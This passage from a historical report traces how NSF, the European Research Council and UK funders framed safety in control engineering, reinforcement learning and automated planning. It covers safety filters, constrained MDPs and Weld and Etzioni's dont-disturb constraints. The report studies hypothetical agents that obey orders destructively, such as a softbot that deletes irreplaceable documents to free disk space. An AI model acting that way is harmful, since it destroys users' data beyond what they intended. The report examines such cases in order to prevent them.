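Later award records routinely combine the two subjects. The table below compares six NSF awards, not all of them from the Cyber-Physical Systems programme. For the 2009 award, the slides on the programme's first year give only the title, investigators and size class. Borrelli, Recht and Sreenath summarize their own project on a single slide in *Safe Learning in Co-Robots*. The other four rows use award abstracts. One is from NSF and describes a project on imitation learning, in which robots learn by copying experts. The other three are in Northeastern University's *Creating Safe Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, on the grants website Grantome, and in CPS-VO's *CAREER*. A dash marks a detail that the record doesn't give.

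| Year | Investigators and subject | Amount | What "safe" denotes | Who or what supplies the constraint | Guarantee promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Borrelli, Bajcsy and Hedrick: active safety in cars | At most $1.5 million | Avoiding crashes | – | "High confidence" |
| 2018 (from award number) | –: imitation learning for robots | – | Acceptable predictions | Experts supply the training data | Safety with high probability |
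| 2019 | Borrelli, Recht and Sreenath: robots that work with people | – | Safe actions around people, including while learning | – | Safety and better performance during learning |
| Undated | Sznaier and Camps: systems that learn as they operate | $880,000 | Safe actions in uncertain, changing situations | "Complex specifications", from an unnamed source | Decisions that can be verified |
| 2021 | Majumdar: drones and robot arms | $400,000 | Staying safe in environments not seen in training | – | A bound on expected performance |
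| 2022 | Yong: infrastructure such as transport and power | – | No serious harm to people or equipment | – | Safety despite errors in models and measurements |

The first row is the most traditional. In the car industry, "active safety" means technology that helps prevent a crash, unlike airbags and seat belts, which protect people during one. Ten years later, Borrelli and colleagues said their challenge was to keep guarantees of safety and performance while moving from "model-driven" to "data-driven" robots. Their robots would update models of themselves and of nearby people in real time, and use those models to predict what would happen next.

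The guarantees vary in strength. Anirudha Majumdar at Princeton asked how likely a drone trained on a thousand sets of obstacles was to stay safe among new ones. In the abstract, he promised bounds on expected performance, which is an average. If each flight scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, an upper bound of 0.05 would mean that the drone crashes in at most one in twenty new environments on average, but it would not identify which ones. A safe set in the control engineer's sense is a stronger guarantee because it rules out every crash that the model covers.

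None of the six records identifies who decides what counts as unsafe. The imitation learning project comes closest, because experts' demonstrations partly show what the experts consider acceptable. But its abstract offers guarantees on the "acceptability of the predictions" without specifying who judges acceptability. In the other projects, the investigators seem to have assumed that the safety constraint would be available.

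These six awards were chosen for their subject, so they can't show how much of NSF's portfolio concerned safe learning or whether that share was growing.

### How control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers compared notes

By 2021, control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers were working on the same problem in different terms. Control engineers design a controller that chooses inputs to minimize a cost, while reinforcement learning researchers train a policy that chooses actions to maximize a reward. Brunke and colleagues wrote their survey, with support from Canada's public research council, partly to give the two groups a common vocabulary. They pointed out that a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. They also reported that the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of publications to more than a thousand since the last major review,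 which covered work up to 2015.

Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers differed in their assumptions as well as their vocabulary. Control engineers traditionally start with a model of the machine and derive guarantees from it, while reinforcement learning researchers often assume no model, which lets them work on unfamiliar systems but leaves them little to base a proof on.

To compare the two kinds of work, Brunke and colleagues defined three levels of safety. Let c be a function of the state x, the action u and random noise w that is zero or negative when the system respects a constraint. At the highest level, c ≤ 0 at every step. At the middle level, the system meets the constraint with at least some chosen probability p:

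$$\Pr\big(c(x,u,w)\le 0\big)\ge p$$

At the lowest level, the designer only encourages the system to satisfy the constraint, for example by subtracting points for violations or by limiting their expected total. Most of the reinforcement learning methods in the survey were at this level. Safety filters and other methods from control engineering typically reached one of the two higher levels.

Brunke and colleagues illustrated the difference on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole without leaving a set stretch of track. They trained several controllers with a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, each for more than nine hours of simulated time. Adding a penalty for getting close to the limits substantially reduced violations during training, and a method that corrected unsafe actions reduced them further. In a separate test, they added a safety filter based on predictions of the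 cart's motion to a mediocre learned controller that had broken the limits, and the cart then stayed within them.

Engineers usually design a safety filter separately from the controller, so the controller may keep issuing commands that the filter blocks. The system then stays safe but performs worse than it could.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the model is accurate, which is their main weakness. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s². The car now needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking, so the filter waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away and the car hits it at about 13 m/s.

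Brunke and colleagues showed the same effect with a simulated drone. They gave a standard controller a model that overstated the drone's mass by 50%. The controller underestimated how far the drone would move at full thrust, and the drone quickly exceeded its position limit. A second controller started with the same wrong model but corrected it using 800 measurements, equivalent to 80 seconds of flight. It kept the drone within the limit, with a margin that reflected how uncertain its predictions were.

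Learning can therefore make a guarantee more trustworthy as well as threaten it. Engineers could instead assume very large errors from the start, but Fisac and colleagues note that this shrinks the safe set and leaves the learning algorithm less room to explore. If they assume errors that are too small, the guarantee may not apply to the real machine. In a 2022 abstract, Sze Zheng Yong gave this dilemma as the reason for the project. Yong warned that a mismatch between model and reality can "disable existing safety and security protection", while methods that don't learn may be too cautious.

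The assumptions are also hard to check in advance. Brunke and colleagues note that many proofs require a known limit on disturbances or on how abruptly the robot's behaviour can change, and that engineers can rarely confirm these limits before the robot operates. Most methods also assume that the robot can measure its own state directly, though it may have to infer that state from camera images. Many researchers had tested their methods only on toy problems.

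Engineers have since moved to more demanding machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a jet aircraft. The US Air Force's research office funded the work, and the researchers include Aaron Ames, lead author of the 2016 paper. According to *Physical AI*, a filter still needs up-to-date estimates of the machine's state with justified error bounds, a physically possible corrective action, and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

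*Human-AI Safety* proposes using filters on generative AI too. In one of its hypothetical examples, an AI system detects that its advice could lead to an accident and changes the wording to specify a microwave-safe bowl. A car's filter can use equations for speed and distance, but a filter for conversation would have to rely on a learned model of what the person will do next, and that model's errors would be much harder to bound reliably.

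## How did research on automated planning treat harm and side effects?

Harm is harder to prevent in automated planning than in control engineering, where engineers usually know which disaster they want to avoid, such as a car hitting an obstacle. A planner may choose any sequence of actions that reaches its goal, and some of those sequences do damage that nobody thought to rule out. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed a way for planners to avoid such damage. Three NSF awards, two grants from the Office of Naval Research and a University of Washington fund helped pay for the work.

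### Classical planning

A classical planner starts from a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Many planners work backwards from the goal. To print a compressed file, for example, the planner adds a print action, finds that printing requires an uncompressed file, and adds an earlier action to uncompress it. Any plan that reaches the goal counts as a solution, whatever else it changes.

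Researchers kept planning manageable by making strong assumptions. NSF's abstract for an award to Martha Pollack at the University of Pittsburgh listed several, including that the agent's knowledge and the effects of its actions are certain, and that its goals and environment do not change.

### Obeying an order and doing damage

Weld and Etzioni describe a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Their other example is a "softbot", a program that acts by issuing commands to a computer system. Ordered to bring disk use below 90%, it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) explain in *Building Softbots for UNIX* that Etzioni's group worked on softbots partly because they were cheap to experiment with.

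In both cases the agent carries out the order correctly. Weld and Etzioni took their remedy from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots must put protecting people ahead of obeying orders. They wanted a version of this priority that a planner could apply without an impractical amount of computation.

Weld and Etzioni wanted a planner to stop at the first acceptable plan. An obvious approach was to give it a utility function, which ranks possible states of the world by how desirable they are, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Making the agent prove that each action was harmless would also take too long. Engineers could build safe reactions into an agent by hand, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal, and again for every user with a different idea of harm.

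### The dont-disturb constraint

Weld and Etzioni instead let the user write down conditions that the agent must never destroy. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. C is a condition such as "file f exists", and θ replaces its variables with particular objects. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta$$

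The symbol ⊨ means that the condition follows from the description of the state. So any instance of C that is true at the start must still be true after every action, which makes this a safety property in the logical sense.

The agent does not have to make C true where it was already false. Suppose C requires that nobody else can read a user's files. If other people can already read one file when the agent starts, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not expose any more files.

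Comparing everything with the initial state also prevents constraints from contradicting each other. An agent told not to disturb a file's readability or its unreadability can obey by leaving the setting alone, whereas no agent could obey a requirement that the file be both readable and unreadable.

### Freeing disk space safely

To protect the documents, the user gives the softbot this constraint:

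$$\text{dont-disturb}\big(\text{written.to.tape}(f)\ \lor\ \text{isa}(f,\text{file})\big)$$

Every file must either still exist or have a backup on tape. The softbot then receives an order to reduce disk use, and its planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup.

Before adding the deletion to the plan, the planner compares its effects with the constraint. Deletion makes "paper.tex is a file" false, so the constraint now depends entirely on whether a backup exists. The check returns the condition under which the deletion would do harm, which is that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner has four possible responses, which Weld and Etzioni call repairs:

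| Repair | How it works | Can the planner use it here? |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accept the action because its harmful effect was already true at the start | No, because paper.tex still exists |
| Confront | If the effect happens only under some condition, make that condition false first | No, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | Make another part of the constraint true, so the effect does no harm | Yes, by copying the file to tape |
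| Refuse | Leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal | Yes |

Confrontation would be possible with a different command, such as one that empties a folder. That command would delete paper.tex only if the file was in the folder, so the softbot could move it out first.

Evasion is the useful repair here. The backup has to exist after the deletion, and deleting a file doesn't create one, so it must exist beforehand. The planner derives this by tracing the requirement back through the deletion, then adds "paper.tex is on tape" as a new subgoal. The resulting plan copies the file to tape and then deletes it, which frees the space without losing the document.

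If the softbot had no tape drive, the planner would have to rule out the deletion and look for space elsewhere. If it found none, the softbot should decline the order, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal.

### The cost of checking

The check takes little computation. Its running time is proportional to the number of effects an action has times the number of elementary conditions in the constraint. Checking the deletion of one file against the tape constraint involves one effect and two conditions. The planner repeats the check for every constraint each time it adds an action.

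The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, which may speed up the search, but the remaining solutions may be much longer, and in some cases the planner may never stop. Weld and Etzioni could therefore promise that the planner would detect potential harm quickly, but not that it would find a safe plan quickly.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions only matter once the agent has finished. A constraint against ever blocking a highway lane would stop the construction robot from bringing in its steamroller. What the user wants is for the robot to take the steamroller away again, and for this Weld and Etzioni defined a weaker constraint, restore. With G for the user's goal and Wₙ for the final state, a plan satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

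$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \big(W_n \models C\theta\ \text{ or }\ G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

Any instance of condition C that was true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. For example, a softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them, but must compress them again afterwards, except for any file the user asked to have uncompressed.

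The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring tidiness. It then identifies the conditions that the plan's actions would disturb and adds cleanup goals. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it moves on to the next.

So safety takes priority over the user's order, which takes priority over tidiness. The procedure is more lenient than the formula, since it also allows a mess that the goal didn't require but the planner couldn't clean up. Even if two actions would both reach the goal and only one makes a permanent mess, the planner may choose the messy one before it checks for tidiness. Weld and Etzioni reported that this had not happened in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because most actions on computers and in kitchens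 are reversible, and because an agent can usually do its cleanup tasks in any order.

### What the constraints could not cover

These guarantees depend on the assumptions of classical planning. The agent must know the initial state completely and correctly, its actions must have predictable effects, and nothing else may change the world. If the tape drive failed without reporting an error, or a colleague erased the tape between the two steps, the softbot would delete the only copy of the document.

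Users also have to think of the right constraints. Someone who protects documents but forgets about photographs leaves the photographs unprotected. Weld and Etzioni did not present their two constraints as the "right" way to represent harm, and they ended with a long list of open questions.

One problem was how to limit the use of resources. Some goals legitimately require consuming resources, so the agent can't preserve or restore everything. Weld and Etzioni suggested requiring the agent to use as little as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might again mean examining every plan.

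They were also unsure how to handle the part of Asimov's law that forbids harm through inaction. They considered extending the constraints to cover other people's actions, so that an agent would try to stop a user named Sam from deleting documents, or would tidy up after him. But the agent wouldn't know Sam's goals and might undo work he was still doing. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers and neglect useful tasks. Alignment researchers later worked on a related problem, which they called side effects.

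### Did the funders ask for this?

The three NSF awards were probably given to support early-career researchers rather than to fund work on harm. Two of the award numbers fit awards that Etzioni lists, a Research Initiation Award from 1992 and a Young Investigator Award from 1993. The Young Investigator Award was worth $312,500 with matching funds and covered his work on softbots in general, including the web search service MetaCrawler. The third award is probably the Presidential Young Investigator award that Weld received in 1989, because its number is close to that of the one Thomas Dean of Brown University received that year. NSF justified Dean's award mainly by praising his record and abilities.

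The abstracts of 15 other NSF awards for planning and related research, from fiscal years 1989 to 1997, give some idea of what the agency and its applicants emphasized. The awards totaled about $3.8 million. This is a convenience sample, so it can't show how common any theme was across NSF's portfolio, and it excludes the three awards behind Weld and Etzioni's paper.

None of the 15 abstracts mentions harm, and only one uses the word "safe". It describes a Duke University project on planning and reinforcement learning. The research was about solving larger problems, but in the abstract's last sentence NSF suggests that the methods will help create systems that are "more efficient, safe, and reliable".

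Several abstracts mention uses in which a bad plan could hurt someone. NSF funded a University of Washington project with applications in medical decision-making, and suggested that a planner being developed at the University of Arizona might help launch a space shuttle. A project at the University of Texas at Arlington was to be tested on unmanned ground vehicles, and NSF promised that the project's techniques would be "formally verified". But the obstacles these abstracts describe are slow algorithms and unrealistic assumptions.

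The same is true of work close to Weld's own. In fiscal year 1993 NSF awarded the University of Washington $400,000 to develop ZENO, a planner that could handle time and continuous change. According to the abstract, the project would prove that ZENO is sound (its plans work) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists). Weld and Etzioni considered using ZENO to enforce their safety constraints, but judged such planners too inefficient.

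NSF paid for the research but, on this evidence, did not ask for work on harm. It also paid other researchers to relax the assumptions that limited Weld and Etzioni's method. Pollack's project dealt with changing goals and environments, and the Arizona project dealt with uncertain outcomes. The work was slow. A decade after the First Law paper, NSF gave Dana Nau at the University of Maryland $140,000 to remove assumptions such as perfect knowledge and a static environment, according to the Institute for Systems Research's *Dana Nau is PI for 'Pushing the Boundaries of AI Planning'* (2004).

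Safety was more prominent in a later planning award from the Cyber-Physical Systems programme, whose calls did ask for it. In *Real-time, Simulation-based Planning and Asynchronous Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bekris set out to replace human decision-making with computation on a new scale, in fields such as transport and power. NSF, which funded the project under the 2009 economic stimulus law, described a planning framework that "focuses on safety issues". One award can't establish a trend, but this one fits the pattern of applicants following a call's wording. Weld returned to harm in planning with a private grant from the Future of Life Institute, *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*.

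### Plans that change and actions that may fail

An agent that learns may alter a plan after someone has checked it. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory addressed this problem in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), with support from the Office of Naval Research. Her agents verified a plan against fixed constraints before using it, and again each time learning changed it. Because repeating the whole verification could make an agent too slow, Gordon proved that certain kinds of change could never break certain kinds of constraint. For other changes, she developed faster checks that re-examined only part of the plan.

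NASA had a more immediate reason to check plans, because a bad one could make it lose a spacecraft. In May 1999, its Remote Agent software planned and carried out activities aboard the probe Deep Space 1. Before the flight, Martin Feather and Ben Smith at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote a program that checked whether the planner's output obeyed its constraints. Other NASA researchers verified part of the software that carried out the plans and found five errors. During the flight, the software stopped because of a similar error in a part they had not verified.

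Both projects still treated a constraint as something a plan either meets or breaks, which is hard to do when actions have uncertain results. *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty* (Blythe, 1999) reported renewed interest in planners that could handle this uncertainty and weigh possible outcomes against each other. Many such planners use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. The planner looks for a policy π, which specifies an action for each state.

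A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on some cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, r is the reward and c is the cost, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later events less weight. 𝔼 is an average over everything that might happen, and d is the highest average cost the designer will accept. Eitan Altman of Inria, France's public research institute for computing, wrote the standard textbook on these models in 1999. He was interested largely in communication networks, where the cost might be a delay rather than an injury.

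Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel in 10 minutes by a rough route that breaks 4% of parcels, or in 20 minutes by a smooth route that breaks none. A strict ban on breakages would rule out the rough route. If the designer accepts an average breakage rate of 1%, the fastest policy takes the rough route on a randomly chosen quarter of trips, and the average delivery takes 17.5 minutes. This policy limits the rate of harm, but some people's parcels will still break.

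Achiam, Held and colleagues adapted this approach to reinforcement learning in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their algorithm is designed to keep each new policy close to the cost limit throughout training, and they tested it on simulated robots. NSF supported Achiam through a university centre for computer security, and Siemens and an industry-backed programme on driving also funded the project.

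In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel required a learning agent to keep at least a chosen probability of being able to return to where it started, whereas a safety filter overrides the agent's dangerous actions. They tested this rule on a simulated rover exploring Martian terrain, where the rover might enter a crater and be unable to climb out. Like restore, the rule relies on reversibility, but the rover only has to be able to return and need not do so.

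### NSF's Smart and Autonomous Systems programme

NSF addressed the conduct of autonomous agents more directly in a programme on "intelligent physical systems", such as robots, driverless cars and smart power grids. In the first call, *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* (2016), NSF sought systems that could work for long periods with little or no supervision, and expected to spend $16.5 million on 25 to 40 awards.

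"Ethical" was one of five research themes in the call. NSF wanted systems to follow "societal and legal rules" and to consider the consequences of their actions as well as how to achieve their tasks. Systems should also recognize moral imperatives and avoid "commands and actions" that violate those imperatives. This is close to Weld and Etzioni's view that an agent should sometimes refuse an order. NSF's example was a drone that turns off its camera when it points inside a private home.

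The other themes were awareness of the system's own limits, learning from experience, reasoning with broad knowledge, and carrying out instructions. NSF accepted that instructions might be vague, and wanted "quantifiable confidence" that the system would act within the user's intent. The order given to the softbot to free disk space was similarly incomplete, because it didn't specify which files mattered. But Weld and Etzioni could not have applied with the softbot, because NSF excluded research relevant only to agents without a physical body.

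NSF revised the call two years later in *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* (2018). It expected to spend $12 million on 15 to 25 awards, and it required all the systems to have broad knowledge instead of treating that as a separate theme. It also put more emphasis on conflicts between ethics and the task. The drone now had to weigh complete surveillance against privacy before turning off its camera, and systems were to consider "tradeoffs" between following the rules and achieving their tasks. Weld and Etzioni had avoided such tradeoffs by ranking safety above the goal in every case.

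Applicants did not have to work on ethics in either year, because NSF presented the themes as illustrations and a project could concentrate on a different one. NSF was stricter about evidence, and in 2018 it would return without review any proposal for the larger class of awards that lacked a plan describing a physical testbed, hypotheses, experiments, measures of success and statistical analyses.

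The word "safety" doesn't appear in either call's theme descriptions. NSF used it for the neighbouring Cyber-Physical Systems programme, which it said supported research on safety, security and reliability. That programme therefore suited applicants worried about a robot hitting someone, while those worried about a robot obeying a bad order had a better case under "ethical". NSF did not specify in either call who would decide which societal rules a machine should follow, or what the machine should do where people disagree about them.

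## How did European and other national funders describe safety?

Applicants for American awards had good reason to repeat the wording of the call, so it is somewhat unclear whose view of safety their abstracts express. This is less of a problem with the European Research Council (ERC), whose main grants have no set themes. In the call text reproduced in CORDIS's *ERC Consolidator Grant*, the ERC offered up to €2 million over five years to researchers who were still consolidating their own teams, and required them to show that their proposals were ground-breaking, ambitious and feasible. Applicants who wrote about safety chose to do so, but they still had to persuade expert reviewers and may have picked words they expected reviewers to like.

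CORDIS is the EU's database of funded research. The useful part of each entry is the "Objective", which the applicant wrote. In the Objective for VERIWARE, a verification project, the applicant even switches to the first person with "I will lead a team of researchers". Newer entries also have a simpler summary that describes the project from outside and can differ from the Objective. In the Objective for FUN2MODEL, a deep learning project, the applicant wants to "guarantee safety, robustness and fairness", while the summary only mentions making decisions "with fairness and safety in mind".

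### Seven ERC projects

The seven projects below come from verification and control, and some also use planning. They were chosen by subject from a much larger portfolio, which the European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* puts at 1,048 AI projects between 2007 and 2022. They therefore can't show how common safety was as a topic.

| Project and investigator | Call | Amount | Danger | Guarantee sought |
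|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIWARE, Marta Kwiatkowska | 2009 | €2.06 million | Everyday devices whose software faces uncertainty and limited resources | Predictable, robust behaviour, checked by probabilistic verification |
| QUAREM, Thomas Henzinger | 2010 | €2.33 million | None named | Measures of how good a system is |
| FUN2MODEL, Kwiatkowska | 2018 | €2.4 million | Opaque, unstable neural networks | Safety, robustness and fairness in complex decisions |
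| RADDICS, Andreas Krause | 2018 | €2.0 million | Trial and error on real machines | No unsafe states, with high probability |
| CO-MAN, Sandra Hirche | 2019 | Up to €2 million | Unpredictable human behaviour | Control with performance guarantees |
| VAMOS, Henzinger | 2020 | Not given | Software that is hard to verify | Warnings or intervention, on a "best-effort" basis |
| DEUCE, Nils Jansen | 2022 | €1.5 million | Learning agents with nothing to keep their behaviour correct | Safe and correct exploration |

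The amount for VERIWARE comes from CORDIS. Those for QUAREM and RADDICS come from a website that republishes EU data (Opendata, web and dolomites, *Quantitative Reactive Modeling* and *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*). The other two exact figures come from announcements by the University of Oxford (*Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced*) and VERSEN (*ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen*, 2022). The five known amounts total about €10.3 million.

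Kwiatkowska and Henzinger each appear twice, so their earlier and later abstracts can be compared. In 2009 Kwiatkowska wrote about software in the devices people rely on for banking and healthcare. In 2010 Henzinger proposed "quantitative fitness measures" for systems that react to their surroundings, according to CORDIS. Neither abstract contains "safe" or "safety". Their later abstracts both do, and both also mention fairness.

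The ERC had not asked for this change. It probably happened partly because the technology had changed. By 2018 Kwiatkowska was writing about the "black-box nature and instability" of neural networks that companies were already putting into virtual assistants and self-driving cars. The mention of fairness may owe more to the wider debate about algorithms that make decisions about people. Two researchers are too few to show whether the research itself had changed or only the fashionable way to describe it.

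The researchers were concerned about safety even though the early abstracts did not use the word. VERIWARE's final report, published on CORDIS as *Final Report Summary*, opens with a scene featuring a girl with a pacemaker, a robot that makes tea and a drone that delivers milk. QUAREM's final report mentions safe operation in its first sentence.

### What the ERC projects promised

Henzinger's first project, QUAREM, aimed to measure differences between systems that traditional verification methods missed. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, those methods divided systems into safe and unsafe and could not rank them any further. Two flight-control programs may both be safe although one responds faster, or both be unsafe although one comes much closer to meeting its specification.

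One of their methods was to analyse a simplified model that always overestimates what the real system uses. If the model needs at most 80 megabytes of memory and the aircraft's computer has 100, the real program will fit. If the estimate was too high to be useful, the researchers added detail to the model and tried again.

Krause's project dealt with learning on physical equipment, described in its CORDIS abstract as "a highly dangerous proposition". It built on SafeOpt, a method for tuning a system without ever trying a dangerous setting, even though nobody knows at the start which settings are dangerous. One intended use was a free-electron laser. Suppose an operator turns a dial on such a laser, and the beam's energy loss must never exceed 10 units. At setting 5, the loss is 4. If the loss can't change by more than 2 units per step of the dial, every setting from 2 to 8 must be safe. The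 operator then tries setting 7 and measures a loss of 5, which extends the known safe range up to 9.5.

SafeOpt does this with a statistical model and noisy measurements, so it can guarantee safety only with high probability. The guarantee also depends on knowing how abruptly the loss can change, the kind of condition Krause's abstract calls "some regularity assumptions". The method needs a safe setting to start from, and part of the grant was for finding one using simulations.

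Hirche, a control engineer at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), wanted guarantees for machines that work closely with people. Her two test cases were systems that help diagnose Parkinson's disease and robots that guide rehabilitation. TUM's *Imaging. Robotics. Simulations. Solar cells* calls a mathematical proof of reliability "indispensable" in safety-critical uses, but such a proof requires an accurate model, and people are hard to model. In the CORDIS abstract, Hirche proposed learning a model of each user that also estimates its own uncertainty, and making the controller act on that estimate. She gave equal weight to safety and to each user's experience. A later CORDIS report describes a method that learns from traffic data how people behave and uses the result in the controller.

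Jansen approached the same problem from verification. According to the CORDIS abstract for DEUCE, reinforcement learning agents generally lack any mechanism to keep their behaviour correct. Model checking, which searches every possible behaviour of a model, could provide one, but like reachability analysis it becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Jansen proposed using machine learning to build a smaller model that keeps only what matters for correctness, with guarantees that still hold if the model is somewhat wrong.

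Jansen won the grant in late 2022, and the project's framing then changed. CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, a progress report covering 2023 to mid-2025, has a new opening that describes safe AI as "one of the main goals our scientific community needs to achieve", but its objectives are almost word for word those of the original abstract.

In his second project, which ISTA's *Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software* page dates to 2022–2026, Henzinger promised less than in his first but covered more kinds of problem. The project's monitors are programs that watch other software as it runs and warn or intervene if something goes wrong. They resemble the safety filters of control engineering but also check for bias, breaches of security policy and other statistical problems. In the CORDIS abstract, Henzinger accepts that monitors will be imperfect and will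 work from incomplete specifications. A later CORDIS report, *Vigilant Algorithmic Monitoring of Software*, includes errors, attacks and uses that the designers never expected among the dangers.

Such a monitor can't prove whether software is fair. It can only give an estimate, which becomes more precise as decisions add up. If loan software has approved 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the gap could easily be chance. No single loan decision proves bias, whereas two trains on a single-track bridge violate a safety property at a definite moment.

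### The UK's principles of robotics

UK research councils did set themes, and public trust was prominent in them from early on. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group wrote five principles, which EPSRC put online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them. The principles were advice to people who design, sell and use robots, not a funding programme, so they had no budget to compare with those of later programmes.

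Joanna Bryson, one of the participants, described the councils' motives six years later in a talk, *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016). She said EPSRC feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that this would damage the economy. The government wanted the media to pay more attention to how safe robots were. The academics worried instead that people are too ready to treat machines as persons, and that companies and governments could exploit this.

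This is one person's recollection, although Bryson adds that others who wrote the principles agreed with it. The published text supports the part about food. Boden and colleagues warn that irresponsible work could leave roboticists in the position of genetic modification scientists, "where nothing they say in the press has any consequence".

In the principles, safety means product safety. The third principle is that robots are products and that designers should use processes which assure their safety and security. Boden and colleagues point to the existing standards and tests for household appliances and toys, and want similar ones for robots "so that people can trust and have confidence in them".

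Boden and colleagues also rejected the idea, which Weld and Etzioni had taken from Isaac Asimov, that a machine should itself put avoiding harm above obeying orders. They doubted that a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm. Their main objection was that Asimov's laws give robots duties that belong to people. So if a care robot records a patient day and night, its designers must balance the medical benefit against the patient's privacy, perhaps by including an off-switch. In its 2016 call for autonomous systems, NSF wanted the machine to do some of this balancing, as with the drone that turns off its camera outside a private home.

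Treating robots as products works best when they have a settled use. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that what counts as safe depends on how people define the task. Engineers know what to test in a toaster because it has one task, but a companion robot in a family home may have many, including some that nobody foresaw when it was built.

### The Safe and Trusted AI doctoral centre

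By 2019 the UK was paying to train specialists in "safe and trusted" AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, chose King's College London and Imperial College London to run a doctoral centre with that name, as part of a £100 million national investment in AI training and research. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) does not give the centre's share. The centre planned to take about 65 students in five yearly intakes.

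King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019) defines "safe" and "trusted" separately. A system is safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and trusted if the average user can have confidence in it and its decisions. Safety therefore depends on evidence, while trust depends on what users believe, so people may be confident in a system that nobody has checked.

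The centre gave driverless cars and image recognition as areas where systems may be unsafe because they lack assurance. It said that even accurate systems could be biased, ignore social norms, or make decisions that users and engineers don't understand. It proposed to address all these problems with "model-based" AI, in which a system's knowledge is written in an explicit language that people can inspect and computers can verify.

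Automated planning was one of the centre's core subjects because it can produce solutions that are "correct by construction". This guarantee covers only the task as specified. A plan to free disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents would also be correct by construction, unless the specification required keeping them.

Other UK training centres used "safe" in a more physical sense. UKRI's *EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems (CDT-RAS)* had the theme "safe interactions", and the first kind of interaction it lists is robots touching and handling things without doing damage.

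### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was the largest of these UK programmes. UKRI announced it as a way of "tearing down barriers that can prevent society from trusting and using" such systems, according to Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’*. The programme covered software as well as cars, drones and robots, whereas NSF had excluded agents without a physical body from its programme on autonomous systems.

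UKRI (2021) put the total funding for its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme at £33.7 million. A hub at the University of Southampton received £12 million (University of Southampton, *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, 2020), and UKRI offered up to £20.5 million for seven research projects called nodes. Each node covered one of seven topics, which were trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation (Research Connect, *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*). Safety was not one of them, although UKRI wanted the programme as a whole to make systems "safe, reliable, resilient, ethical and trusted".

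UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists only six nodes. None covers responsibility, so UKRI opened a separate £3 million call on that topic in February 2021. UKRI wanted ways to trace who is responsible for a system's decisions and failures. The call names twelve disciplines that applicants might come from, as examples, and only computer science and engineering are technical.

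In the 2021 call, UKRI warned that autonomous systems may behave in unexpected and harmful ways outside controlled conditions, where they encounter more people and more variables. It added that such events could make the systems less acceptable and "compromise widespread deployment". DARPA had also presented lack of trust as an obstacle to deployment, but it was concerned with the military's willingness to rely on its own machines, and it proposed to build that trust with technical evidence. UKRI wanted technical evidence too, along with suitable laws, human oversight and attention to social context.

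### Germany and Belgium

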